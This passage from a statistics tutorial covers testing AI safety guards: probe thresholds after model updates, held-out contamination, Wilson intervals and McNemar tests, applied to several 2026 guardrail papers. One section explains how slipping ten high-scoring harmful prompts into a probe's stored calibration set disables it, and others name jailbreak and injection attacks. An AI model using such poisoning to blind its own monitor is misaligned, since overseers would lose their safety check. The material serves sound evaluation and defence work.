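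Biswas ran the BIPIA attacks against a Qwen2.5-7B model with no other defence, and 41% succeeded. Of those, ProtectAI v2 had missed 64% and Prompt Guard 2 (86M) had missed 60%.

### When the model behind a guard changes

A threshold can also fail on the same cases when a newer release replaces the language model behind a probe like Fomin's, because the probe's scores change. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes on one version of a model and set the threshold to block 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the next version, running 18 such tests on 16 updates of public models. The table gives five of these tests.

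| Update | AUC, before → after | FPR after ÷ FPR before | Recall, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 0.917 → 0.911 | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 0.920 → 0.921 | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0.916 → 0.916 | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% |
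| OLMo-2-7B, between two training stages | 0.986 → 0.986 | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% |

A base model only continues text, and its "instruct" version is trained further to follow instructions. In the first row, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio of 17.4 is slightly higher than the ratio of those two figures because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from many random splits of the prompts.

AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 tests. The FPR at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, which mostly covered updates from a base model to its instruct version. In the other nine, which mostly covered updates between instruct versions, the FPR at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The kind of update may not explain this difference, because in the first group Shire and Kim gave the instruct models plain text without the chat format they normally receive.

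Shire and Kim could explain most of the changes in FPR by changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores. Using both, they reproduced the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons from the second group. Using only a uniform shift, as in the example with scores from 0 to 100, they could do this in 46.

A developer who checks only AUC after an update would miss these failures. Shire and Kim tested a rule that raises an alarm if AUC falls by at least 0.05 or drops below 0.70. On probes from many layers of the first group's models, the rule detected 1.9% of the cases in which the FPR had at least doubled or halved. They also tested a check that runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and counts how many the probe blocks. It detected 93.6% of these cases and raised no alarm in 88.6% of the others.

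The same stored prompts can also be used to reset the threshold. When Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 of them, the FPR returned to within about 2% of its target in all nine tests of the first group. For the first Mistral update, the new threshold lowered recall from 79.1% to 35.1%, below the 39.6% measured before the update. The apparent doubling of recall after the update came from the probe blocking more prompts of every kind.

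Re-setting the threshold gives attackers a new target, because anyone who can add prompts to the stored set can disable the probe. A 1% threshold is set so that ten out of 1,000 stored prompts score at or above it. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the harmless prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, those became the ten, and the threshold rose above the score of every harmless prompt. The probes then caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts.

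The stored prompts should also include hard negatives. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the false positive rate on the ordinary test prompts rose by only 17%, but the probe blocked more than twice as many prompts as before on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

### Revising a guard between tests

A held-out set becomes tuning data when a developer uses its errors to change the guard or picks the version that scores best on it, even without reading the individual errors. If 20 versions each have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent errors on 200 test cases, the best one would score about 94% by chance alone. Versions of one guard share many of their errors, so the best score is usually inflated by less than this.

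*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber revises a guard for its customer-facing agents. A language model receives each message along with a list of what the agent is supposed to do, and allows or blocks the message. The researchers tested the guard on 2,000 messages to and from agents in AgentDojo's four domains, then rewrote the list to fix the guard's errors. Accuracy rose from 93.2% to 95.9%, but the second figure is a tuning score because it was measured on the same messages.

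They then repeated the revision, using separate parts of the benchmark for revising and testing. With two halves, accuracy on messages that hadn't guided the revision rose from 92.4% to 96.0%. With three parts, they used the second version's errors on part two to write a third version, which they tested on part three. Accuracy on unseen messages rose from 91.9% to 96.1% and then to 96.7%. Most of the original gain therefore did not come from testing on the tuning data.

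The step from 96.1% to 96.7% is much less certain, since it amounts to about four messages in a part of this size. The third version may also have wrongly blocked more legitimate messages. It wrongly allowed 2.7% of the messages it should have blocked, down from 5.1%. About half of all messages should be blocked, so this alone should have raised accuracy by about 1.2 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.6. If the two versions faced a similar mix of messages, the share of legitimate messages wrongly blocked must have risen by about 1.2 percentage points.

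All the parts come from one benchmark, so these tests remain in-distribution. Pal and colleagues generated many of the attacks from templates, and they don't say whether they kept each template's variants together when they split the data. They also based the labels on the list of permitted tasks that the guard uses. The results show that the revised list works on more messages of the same kind, but not that it works for a new agent or on attacks from another source.

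Uber uses a stricter process for deployed guards. It keeps related conversations, near-duplicates and variants of one attack campaign in the same pool, and separates the errors used to revise a guard from the cases used to test the revision. A new version must pass on clear-cut cases, attacks and samples of real traffic before it can replace the old one.

### Ten rounds of training with fixed tests

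Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, kept two test sets untouched through ten rounds of training. Their guard, based on Qwen3-14B, receives a written policy, such as a $500 limit on transfers, and a proposed tool call. In each round, an attacking model wrote new requests meant to make an agent break a policy. The researchers then trained the guard further on a balanced set of permitted and forbidden calls, including some it had misjudged.

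The in-distribution test has 1,070 runs in new scenarios from groups that also supplied training scenarios. The out-of-distribution test has 304 runs from groups that supplied no training scenarios. Attack success is the share of harmful runs in which at least one forbidden call gets past the guard.

| | Attack success, familiar groups | Harmless runs blocked, familiar groups | Attack success, new groups | Harmless runs blocked, new groups |
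|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.63% | 3.55% | 17.11% | 1.97% |
| After ten rounds | 8.22% | 7.48% | 7.89% | 5.92% |

Attack success fell by more than half in both tests, so the benefit carried over almost completely to new groups of scenarios. But both tests use the same simulated environment, the same ten types of policy and the same policy templates, so this comparison doesn't show how the guard handles a new type of policy.

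Results from other sources are mixed. On PolicyGuardBench, attack success stayed at 9.93%. In a trial with 180 cases outside the original environment, attack success fell from 20.00% to 2.22%, but the share of harmless cases the guard blocked rose by about 13 percentage points.

### Comparing guards at the same false-positive rate

The trained guard blocked more harmless runs in both of Shang and colleagues' main tests, so part of its lower attack success may come from blocking more of everything. Their data allow a rough check. The guard can answer "block" or "verify", and only "block" stops a call in the main test, but the researchers also calculated the results with both answers stopping it. Under this stricter rule, the untrained guard cut attack success in familiar groups to 3.18%, compared with 8.22% for the trained guard under the normal rule, but also blocked 14.58% of harmless runs.

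A developer could apply the strict rule to the untrained guard in a random 36% of runs and the normal rule in the rest. The untrained guard would then block 7.48% of harmless runs, the same as the trained guard, and its expected attack success would be about 13.8%. The trained guard's 8.22% is still clearly lower, but the difference is about half of the original 11.4 points. In the new groups, the same calculation gives an expected attack success of 14.1% for the untrained guard, compared with 7.89% for the trained one, so about two-thirds of the original difference remains. Training therefore improved the guard in both tests, but by less than the unadjusted fall in attack success.

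In a second comparison, Shang and colleagues trained one guard with a fixed collection of attack strategies and another with a collection that grew during training. Under the normal rule, the guard trained with the growing collection had lower attack success in familiar groups (8.22% against 10.84%) but blocked slightly more harmless runs. Under the strict rule, both guards blocked 12.52% of harmless runs, and the advantage disappeared, with attack success of 2.99% for the growing collection and 2.80% for the fixed one.

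Matching is unnecessary when one guard is better on both measures. In the new groups, the trained guard had a lower attack success rate than a prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 (7.89% against 14.47%) and blocked fewer harmless runs (5.92% against 6.58%). In familiar groups, its attack success rate was 2.25 percentage points lower than Haiku's, but it blocked 2.25 percentage points more of the harmless runs, so those figures alone don't show which guard is better.

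For guards with numeric scores, a tester can set each guard's threshold to give the same FPR on a separate set of harmless cases, then compare recall on the test set. The tester still needs to report each guard's FPR on the test set, because FPRs that match on one set may differ on another.

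## How sure one error rate is: Wilson intervals

A guard's measured error rate depends partly on which cases were in the test, so testers often report it with a confidence interval. The formula in most textbooks works poorly for guards because it is least reliable when errors are rare, and it gives an interval of zero width when there are none.

### Where the textbook interval fails

The textbook formula is

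p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

where p̂ is the observed error rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The square root estimates how much p̂ would vary from one sample to another.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, describe a guard with a memory of past attacks. Each entry pairs the conditions for blocking one kind of attack with the conditions for allowing similar harmless requests. In one test, the guard blocked all 320 harmful prompts disguised with FlipAttack, a method that alters a prompt's characters. With p̂ = 0, the textbook interval is 0% ± 0, which implies that the guard never misses. But a guard that misses one attack in 200 would still block all 320 prompts in about a fifth of such tests. If the guard had missed one prompt, the interval would have run from −0.3% to 0.9%, which includes impossible negative error rates.

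*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports the coverage of the textbook interval, which is how often it contains the true rate. When the true rate is 0.5%, a supposedly 95% interval has 94.5% coverage with 591 cases but only 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one error, which are about 15% of all samples. For these samples, the interval's upper limit is 0.5006% with 591 cases, just above the true rate, but 0.4997% with 592, so the interval misses the true rate.

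Many textbooks therefore advise using the formula only when the expected numbers of errors and of correct decisions are both at least five. For a guard with a 1% error rate, that requires at least 500 cases. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still fall to 87.5% or lower under this rule, however large the sample is.

### Finding the rates that fit the count

The textbook formula calculates the spread from the observed rate, so the spread is zero when there are no observed errors. Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, introduced a better method that calculates the spread from each possible true rate. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) calls substituting the observed rate for the true rate a "potentially big mistake".

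The method takes a possible true rate, works out how many errors it would produce on average, and checks whether the observed count is within 1.96 standard deviations of that number. The interval consists of all the rates that pass. For no misses in 320 cases, the check gives:

| Possible true miss rate | Expected misses | Standard deviation | Distance from zero misses (standard deviations) | In the interval? |
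|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 1.26 | 1.27 | yes |
| 1.0% | 3.2 | 1.78 | 1.80 | yes |
| 1.19% | 3.8 | 1.94 | 1.96 | at the limit |
| 1.5% | 4.8 | 2.17 | 2.21 | no |

In general, a rate p passes if

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p) / n

The unknown p is on both sides, so finding the limits means solving a quadratic equation. The two solutions are

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

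Statisticians call this inverting a score test, and *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the full derivation. Both limits always lie between 0 and 1, as *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval* (2026) notes.

A 95% Wilson interval is centred on (errors + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) rather than on the observed rate. This is the rate a tester would get after adding about two errors and two correct decisions to the results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that this shift helps keep the interval from collapsing to zero width. The paper warns against using textbook intervals for small evaluations of language models.

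The 95% is how often intervals built this way contain the true rate, not the probability that one particular interval does. Wilson himself was careful on this point. According to *Maximum Fidelity* (2013), he declined the credit when the statistician Jerzy Neyman named him as the originator of confidence intervals. Choi and colleagues publish 180 Wilson intervals for the guards and unguarded models they tested. Even if every assumption holds, about nine of these probably don't contain the true rate.

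### Comparison with the exact interval

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of Wilson's normal approximation. Its upper limit is the error rate at which a test would produce the observed number of errors or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If there are no errors in n cases, the upper limit p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 320 cases that is 1.15%, slightly below Wilson's 1.19%.

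The exact interval always has at least 95% coverage, but often much more, which makes it wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and a poor choice in practice unless that guarantee is essential. Even then, they say, better exact methods exist. For samples of up to 40, they recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian one. For larger samples, they find several methods about equally good and prefer the simplest, which adds roughly two errors and two correct decisions before applying the textbook formula.

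The Wilson interval's coverage averages close to 95% but can drop when the true error rate is extremely low. In large samples, it falls to 83.8% at a true rate of 0.1765/n, which is 0.055% for 320 cases. About 16% of tests would then have at least one error, and even one error puts the interval's lower limit just above the true rate. These misses all make the guard look worse than it is, so they are unlikely to lead a company to trust a bad guard.

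### How many cases without an error

With p̂ = 0, the condition for p simplifies to p² ≤ z² × p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p and rearranging gives the upper limit:

p ≤ z² / (n + z²)

| Cases, no errors | Wilson upper limit | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.8% | 30.8% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| 176 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 320 | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.38% | 0.37% |

Choi and colleagues report the Wilson limits for 176 and 320 cases, and warn against treating a reported rate of 0.0 as a guarantee. The 176 cases are harmful tasks from AgentHarm. TrustAgent, rather than Membrane, was the guard that admitted none of them under FlipAttack. TrustAgent is an older guard that adds written safety rules to an agent's planning. It also refused 80.7% of the harmless tasks, so its low miss rate is of little practical use.

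Solving the same formula for n gives the number of cases needed to show that an error rate is below a target:

n = z² × (1 − p) / p

A tester needs about 380 cases without an error to meet a 1% target, and about 3,840 to meet a 0.1% target. Each error raises the number of cases needed. For the 1% target, it rises to 563 with one error and 726 with two.

Some testers use a one-sided 95% limit, which is roughly 3/n when there are no errors. With 320 cases, that limit is 0.94%, and 300 cases would be enough to meet the 1% target. The one-sided limit is lower than the two-sided one because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side, so a report should state which limit it uses.

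A guard can easily fail such a test even if it meets the target. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 15% chance of getting through 381 cases without a miss. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 68%. A tester who expects a good guard to miss a few cases should therefore plan a larger test from the start. Adding cases after a bad result until the limit falls below 1% would make the test too easy to pass, because the formula is valid only if the number of cases does not depend on the results.

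### Small sets of difficult cases

In Young's test, Qwen3Guard-8B classified 49 of 145 newly written prompts correctly. The Wilson interval is centred on (49 + 1.92) / (145 + 3.84) = 34.2% and extends 7.6 points either side, from 26.6% to 41.8%. The textbook formula gives 26.1% to 41.5%, and the exact interval is about 26.1% to 42.1%. The choice of method matters little when the rate is not close to 0% or 100%.

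An interval 15 points wide is imprecise, but it can be enough for a decision. The guard's accuracy on the 1,300 public prompts is 91.0%, with an interval of 89.3% to 92.4%, far above the interval for the new prompts. More new prompts of the same kind would narrow that interval but would hardly change the conclusion that the guard does much worse on new prompts. A company that required at least 50% accuracy on such prompts could also reject the guard on this evidence.

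The same 145 prompts can't show which guard is best. LlamaGuard-3-1B got 74 right and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B got 72, so their intervals, 43% to 59% and 42% to 58%, overlap almost entirely. Young would have needed about four times as many prompts to halve the width of these intervals. His ten harmless prompts measure false positives even less precisely, since a guard that allowed all ten could still have an FPR of 27.8%.

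A wide interval matters more when someone uses the rate in another calculation. In StepShield, GPT-4.1-mini with a safety prompt blocked 6 of 108 clean runs, an FPR of 5.6% with an interval of 2.6% to 11.6%. At a base rate of 8.1%, the guard's projected precision was 0.60. With the same recall, it would be 0.77 at the lower limit of the FPR and 0.42 at the upper limit. So the test can't show whether most of the guard's blocks would stop rogue runs or harmless ones.

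Choi and colleagues suggest treating two guards as indistinguishable if their rates on one attack differ by less than 5.4 points for 320 cases or 7.3 points for 176, which is half the width of the widest interval. This is only a rough guide because the guards judged the same prompts, so a paired test can detect smaller differences.

### Repeated decisions about the same cases

The Wilson formula treats every case as a separate piece of evidence. If a tester counts the same evidence several times, n is too large and the interval is too narrow.

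For example, Choi and colleagues tested each guard on six attacks, each time including 320 harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 blocked 3.4% of the harmless prompts in every test, apparently because the prompts were the same. The Wilson interval for one test is 1.9% to 6.0%. Pooling all six tests would give 1,920 decisions and a narrower interval of 2.7% to 4.3%, but the later tests added almost no information about how the guard treats other harmless prompts.

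Repeated runs with different random seeds cause the same problem. Membrane's miss rate of 0.0% under FlipAttack is an average over three runs, so the guard let nothing through in 960 decisions. With n = 960, the Wilson interval's upper limit would be 0.4%. Choi and colleagues use n = 320, which gives a limit of 1.2%, because all three runs use the same 320 prompts. They report the variation between runs separately, as a standard deviation.

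In another part of the paper, however, they do pool the runs. They compared Membrane with the same guard without its memory on hard negatives from two public sets, XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard. The widths of the published intervals imply about 750 decisions on 250 XSTest prompts, and about 4,000 decisions on 1,300 OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Counting each prompt once gives wider intervals:

| Test set | Guard | FPR | Interval, runs pooled | Interval, each prompt counted once |
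|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | with memory | 9.1% | 7.2–11.3% | 6.1–13.3% |
| XSTest | without memory | 16.0% | 13.6–18.8% | 12.0–21.1% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | with memory | 33.5% | 32.0–35.0% | 31–36% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | without memory | 56.9% | 55.4–58.4% | 54–60% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that the separation is "well outside sampling noise" on both sets. The separation is still clear on OR-Bench-Hard, but the corrected XSTest intervals overlap slightly. The separate intervals therefore no longer establish the improvement on XSTest, but because both versions judged the same prompts, the overlap doesn't disprove it either.

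### Steps and templates that belong together

Steps from one agent run also share evidence, even though each step is different. If a guard misreads the user's request, it may block every step that follows from it. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

Here m is the number of cases in each group, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how strongly errors cluster within groups. It is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the guard gets each group either entirely right or entirely wrong.

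Suppose a tester has 1,000 harmless steps, ten from each of 100 interactions, and the guard blocks 50 of the steps. The FPR is 5%, and treating the steps as independent gives an interval of 3.8% to 6.5%. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 1,000 steps carry as much information as about 270 independent ones. Using n = 270 in the Wilson formula gives an interval of 3.0% to 8.3%, which is nearly twice as wide.

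The formula also covers repeated runs. Running 250 prompts three times each gives 750 decisions. If the three runs of each prompt always agree, ρ = 1 and the effective sample size is 250. If they sometimes disagree, it is somewhat higher, so counting each prompt once is a cautious choice.

The design-effect formula works best when the groups are about the same size. Agent data often isn't like that. In AgentHarm-Traj, harmful interactions average more than four times as many steps as harmless ones. A clustered bootstrap handles unequal groups and doesn't require an estimate of ρ. For a set of 100 interactions, the tester:

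1. draws 100 interactions at random from the set, putting each one back after it is drawn, so that some occur several times and others not at all
2. keeps all the steps of each drawn interaction together and calculates the error rate
3. repeats this several thousand times
4. takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the calculated rates.

If a few interactions contain most of the errors, the error rate will vary widely between draws, depending on how often each draw includes those interactions. An ordinary bootstrap that draws single steps would break up the interactions and give an interval that is too narrow.

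Like the textbook interval, the clustered bootstrap interval shrinks to a single point when there are no errors, because every draw has an error rate of zero. The test data can't provide an estimate of ρ in that case either. A cautious alternative is to count interactions instead of steps. No errors in 100 interactions gives an upper limit of 3.7% for the share of interactions with at least one error. If all the interactions have the same number of steps, the error rate per step can't be higher than that share. Treating the 1,000 steps as independent would give a limit of only 0.38%. The bootstrap is also unreliable with only a few groups, because they may not show how much groups vary.

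When attacks are generated from templates, the Wilson interval depends on which new cases it is meant to describe. Suppose a tester generates 300 attacks from ten templates, 30 from each, and the guard catches them all. The upper limit on the miss rate is 1.3% for new attacks from the same ten templates. For attacks from new templates, the tester has only ten independent examples, and the upper limit on the share of templates with at least one attack that gets through is 27.8%.

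### Attacks outside the tested distribution

Even a correctly calculated interval covers only sampling uncertainty. The tutorial *Teaching* explains that the 95% refers to identical, independent repetitions of the sampling procedure. If a guard later receives cases from a different source, its error rate can be far outside the interval. More test cases from the old source would narrow the interval but wouldn't make it more relevant to the new source.

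Membrane's upper limit of 1.2% under FlipAttack applies to a guard whose memory already included examples of that attack. Choi and colleagues also built a memory from only the other five attacks and tested the guard on FlipAttack before it could learn from any examples. It missed 15.0% of the 320 harmful HarmBench prompts. On AgentHarm, the miss rate rose from 0.9%, with an upper limit of 3.8%, to 33.0%. The second memory was also built from fewer harmful prompts (28 instead of 80 for HarmBench and 8 instead of 32 for AgentHarm), so the missing attack may not explain the whole increase.

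When Choi and colleagues left out each of the six attacks in turn, the miss rate on HarmBench ranged from 13.4% for ReNeLLM, which rewrites and nests the harmful request, to 46.6% for PAP, which rephrases it persuasively. Sampling error in each test is at most about 5.5 points either way, so most of the uncertainty about a new attack comes from differences between attacks. Six attacks that the researchers chose themselves are too few to give a reliable interval for a seventh.

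## Whether two guards differ: McNemar's test on the same cases

A confidence interval describes the error rate of one guard. Someone choosing between two guards, or two configurations of one guard, also needs to know whether the difference between them could be due to chance. Testers nearly always run both guards on the same cases, and the two totals are then not enough to tell.

### Why the totals are not enough

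Suppose guard A is right on 90 of 100 cases and guard B on 80. B's 20 failures may include all 10 of A's or none of them.

| | B shares all of A's errors | No shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 70 |
| Only A right | 10 | 20 |
| Only B right | 0 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| p, unpaired test (Fisher's) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| p, paired test (McNemar's) | 0.002 | 0.10 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the guards were equally accurate. By convention, p below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. An unpaired test such as Fisher's treats the results as two separate samples of 100 cases. It uses only the totals, so it gives the same p for both columns. But the first column is much stronger evidence that A is more accurate, because A was right in all ten cases where the guards disagreed, compared with 20 of 30 in the second column.

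The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the paired test in 1947, in *Note on the Sampling Error of the Difference between Correlated Proportions*. It starts from a table of four counts:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | a | b |
| A wrong | c | d |

The discordant pairs, counted in b and c, are the cases that one guard gets right and the other gets wrong. With n cases in total, A's accuracy is (a + b)/n and B's is (a + c)/n. The cases on which the guards agree cancel out, so the difference is (b − c)/n.

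### From disagreements to a p-value

If the two guards are equally accurate, each discordant pair is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact test calculates how often b + c tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts:

p = 2 × [C(b+c, 0) + C(b+c, 1) + … + C(b+c, m)] / 2^(b+c)

Here m is the smaller of b and c, and C(b+c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the b + c pairs. The factor of 2 makes the test two-sided, so it allows for either guard being better. If b and c are equal, p is 1.

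With five discordant pairs that all favour A, p = 2/32 = 0.063. With six, p = 2/64 = 0.031. A test with fewer than six discordant pairs therefore can't give a significant result, no matter how many cases it contains. Each disagreement that goes the other way raises the number A has to win:

| Disagreements A loses | Disagreements A must win for p < 0.05 | Exact p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
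| 1 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.049 |

Many papers use an approximation instead, the chi-squared form of the test:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to p below 0.05. The approximation treats the counts as if they varied smoothly, which makes it too generous when they are small. For five pairs to none it gives χ² = 5 and p = 0.025, although the exact p is 0.063. The continuity correction subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it:

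χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

This gives χ² = 3.2 and p = 0.07 for the same five pairs. A computer runs the exact test almost instantly, so there is little reason to use either approximation today.

### A worked comparison: COGNIT-Guard

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a guard for Chinese-language prompts about law and regulation. The guard is a small language model fine-tuned to give a verdict in one step instead of writing an answer. Many of the harmless prompts are hard negatives, such as one asking whether posting radical slogans abroad would be a crime under a particular article of law. Chen compared the guard with an older kind of classifier based on word frequencies. On 607 test prompts, the guard was right 600 times and the classifier 579 times.

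Chen reports a McNemar χ² of 14.81 but not b and c. Readers can recover them, because b − c must be 600 − 579 = 21. With the continuity correction, χ² = 20² / (b + c), which equals 14.81 only if b + c is 27. (Without the correction, no whole number fits.) So b = 24 and c = 3, and the full table is:

| | Word-frequency classifier right | Word-frequency classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| COGNIT-Guard right | 576 | 24 |
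| COGNIT-Guard wrong | 3 | 4 |

The exact p is 2 × (1 + 27 + 351 + 2,925) / 2²⁷, or about 0.00005. Chen's corrected χ² gives 0.00012. Both are far below 0.05, so the choice of formula doesn't affect the conclusion.

The p-value doesn't tell a buyer how much better the guard is. For that, a tester can report the difference with its own interval. The usual large-sample formula for a 95% interval is

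(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

COGNIT-Guard leads by 3.5 points, with an interval from about 1.8 to 5.1. The formula for this interval becomes unreliable when there are very few discordant pairs.

### Separate tests for harmful and harmless cases

A test on overall accuracy mixes two kinds of error that matter differently to users. Chen also compared false-positive rates. COGNIT-Guard blocked 1 of the 238 harmless prompts, and the word-frequency classifier blocked 14. Chen switched to Fisher's unpaired test, which gave p = 0.0008, although both guards judged the same 238 prompts.

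The paired p-value depends on whether the word-frequency classifier also blocked the one harmless prompt that COGNIT-Guard blocked, which the published totals don't show. Because b = 24 and c = 3 across all prompts, either answer also determines b and c for the 369 harmful prompts, of which COGNIT-Guard missed 6 and the word-frequency classifier missed 14.

| | Both guards blocked that harmless prompt | Only COGNIT-Guard blocked it |
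|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts, b and c | 13 and 0 | 14 and 1 |
| Exact p | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Harmful prompts, b and c | 11 and 3 | 10 and 2 |
| Exact p | 0.057 | 0.039 |

COGNIT-Guard clearly blocks fewer harmless prompts of this kind. The evidence that it also misses fewer harmful ones is borderline, and the p-value might not fall below 0.05. Most of its lead in accuracy comes from the harmless prompts, so the single p-value for accuracy doesn't show this difference.

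An overall test can also completely miss a difference in the kinds of errors two guards make. Chen tested a second, larger model on the same prompts, and in one setting it was also right on 600 of the 607. Two guards with the same total correct always have b = c, so McNemar's test on accuracy gives p = 1. But the published rates show that the larger model blocked four harmless prompts and missed three harmful ones, whereas COGNIT-Guard blocked one harmless prompt and missed six harmful ones. These counts are too small to establish a difference in either error rate, but the overall test would still give p = 1 if they were ten times as large.

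Testers should run McNemar's test once on the harmful cases and once on the hard negatives, and keep ordinary harmless cases out of both tests. If one guard does better on the harmful cases but worse on the hard negatives, the two tests don't show which is better overall, and the tester has to compare the guards at the same false-positive rate.

### Many tests at once

Running more separate tests makes it more likely that some will give a p below 0.05 by chance. Comparing every pair of the ten guards in Young's study takes 45 tests. If all ten guards were equally good, about two of those tests could be expected to look significant.

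*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a harness, a layer of written policy and program code that can allow, rewrite or block an agent's tool calls. A language model proposes a harness, tests it on training tasks, reads the failures and revises it. Li and colleagues repeated this search for five agent models in three domains (a file system, finance and telecoms), which produced 15 harnesses. They tested each harness on 70 held-out attack tasks from the same benchmark and compared the results with those of the same agent without a defence. In half of the tasks the user makes the harmful request, and in the other half an attacker plants it in something the agent reads.

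Here b counts attacks that succeed only without the harness, and c counts attacks that succeed only with it. These are five of the 15 results:

| Agent model and domain | Successful attacks of 70, no defence | Successful attacks of 70, harness | b | c | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, telecoms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| GLM-5, finance | 15 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
| Sonnet 4.6, file system | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
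| Kimi-K2.5, finance | 27 | 7 | 22 | 2 | 0.00004 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, file system | 55 | 31 | 26 | 2 | 0.000003 |

Thirteen of the 15 results have p below 0.05. Bonferroni's correction, the simplest for multiple tests, divides that threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/15 = 0.0033, and eleven results pass. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The same eleven pass, because the twelfth-smallest p is 0.016, above 0.05/4 = 0.0125. The two results that pass only without correction are GLM-5 in finance and Sonnet 4.6 in the file system. The harness may well help there too, but the evidence from those two tests is weaker than it looks when each is considered alone.

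Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, dealt with the same problem differently. They tested Laya, the small decision model that COGNIT-Guard builds on, for weaknesses in ten areas. Before calculating any results for their fixes, they decided to accept only differences with p below 0.01 and a size of at least five points, and they didn't correct for the number of tests. The size requirement also excludes differences that are real but too small to matter.

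Li and colleagues also pooled all 15 comparisons, which gave 385 discordant pairs in favour of the harness, 11 against, and a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸. The harness clearly stops many of these attacks, but that p-value is too small because the 1,050 pairs are not independent. They come from only 210 tasks, each of which five agent models attempted.

Pooling the results also hides attacks that the harness didn't affect. Scams aimed at a financial adviser's clients succeeded in 9 of 15 runs without the harness and 9 of 15 with it. In these cases, the e-mail goes to the person the user named, and the harm is in what it tells them.

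These tests all compare the harness with no defence, so they don't show that it is safer than Progent, an existing defence that limits what each tool call may do. Attacks succeeded about 10% of the time with either defence, but agents completed 80% of their ordinary tasks with the harness and 56% with Progent.

### Randomness that the test leaves out

Li and colleagues state that their intervals and tests cover uncertainty about the fixed held-out tasks, but not randomness in the search for a harness or in the models. A second search might have produced a better or worse harness for the same agent.

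Their other experiments suggest how much this could matter. For Kimi-K2.5 in the file system, the harness from the main experiment let 18.6% of attacks succeed. In a later experiment, the same designer model searched again for a harness for the same agent and domain, with a different setup for the step that reviews each proposal, and the new harness let 8.6% succeed. Part of that drop may come from the new review step, but McNemar's test on either harness would not have shown that such a change was possible.

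Training a guard has the same kind of randomness. Khan and L measured how often Laya changed its answer to a multiple-choice question when they listed the options in a different order. After fine-tuning with shuffled options it did so on 7.2% of questions, compared with 11.4% after fine-tuning on the same examples without shuffling. The paired difference was 4.2 points, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 6.4, so chance in the choice of questions is an unlikely explanation. Then they repeated the training with other random seeds:

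| Training | Answers changed, each seed | Average |
|---|---|---|
| With shuffling | 7.2%, 9.6%, 7.9%, 9.3% | 8.5% |
| Without shuffling | 11.4%, 13.8%, 8.6% | 11.3% |

The best model trained without shuffling beat two of the four trained with it. The interval of 2.2 to 6.4 points fairly describes the first two trained models but is too narrow for a claim about the two training methods. A test over cases may be enough for a company buying a finished guard, because the company cares about that particular guard, but a claim that one method of building guards beats another requires several guards from each.

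A guard may give different answers to the same input, which adds another source of randomness to the comparison. A tester can run each guard several times on every case and use its majority verdict, so that each case still contributes only one pair of verdicts.

### Overlapping intervals

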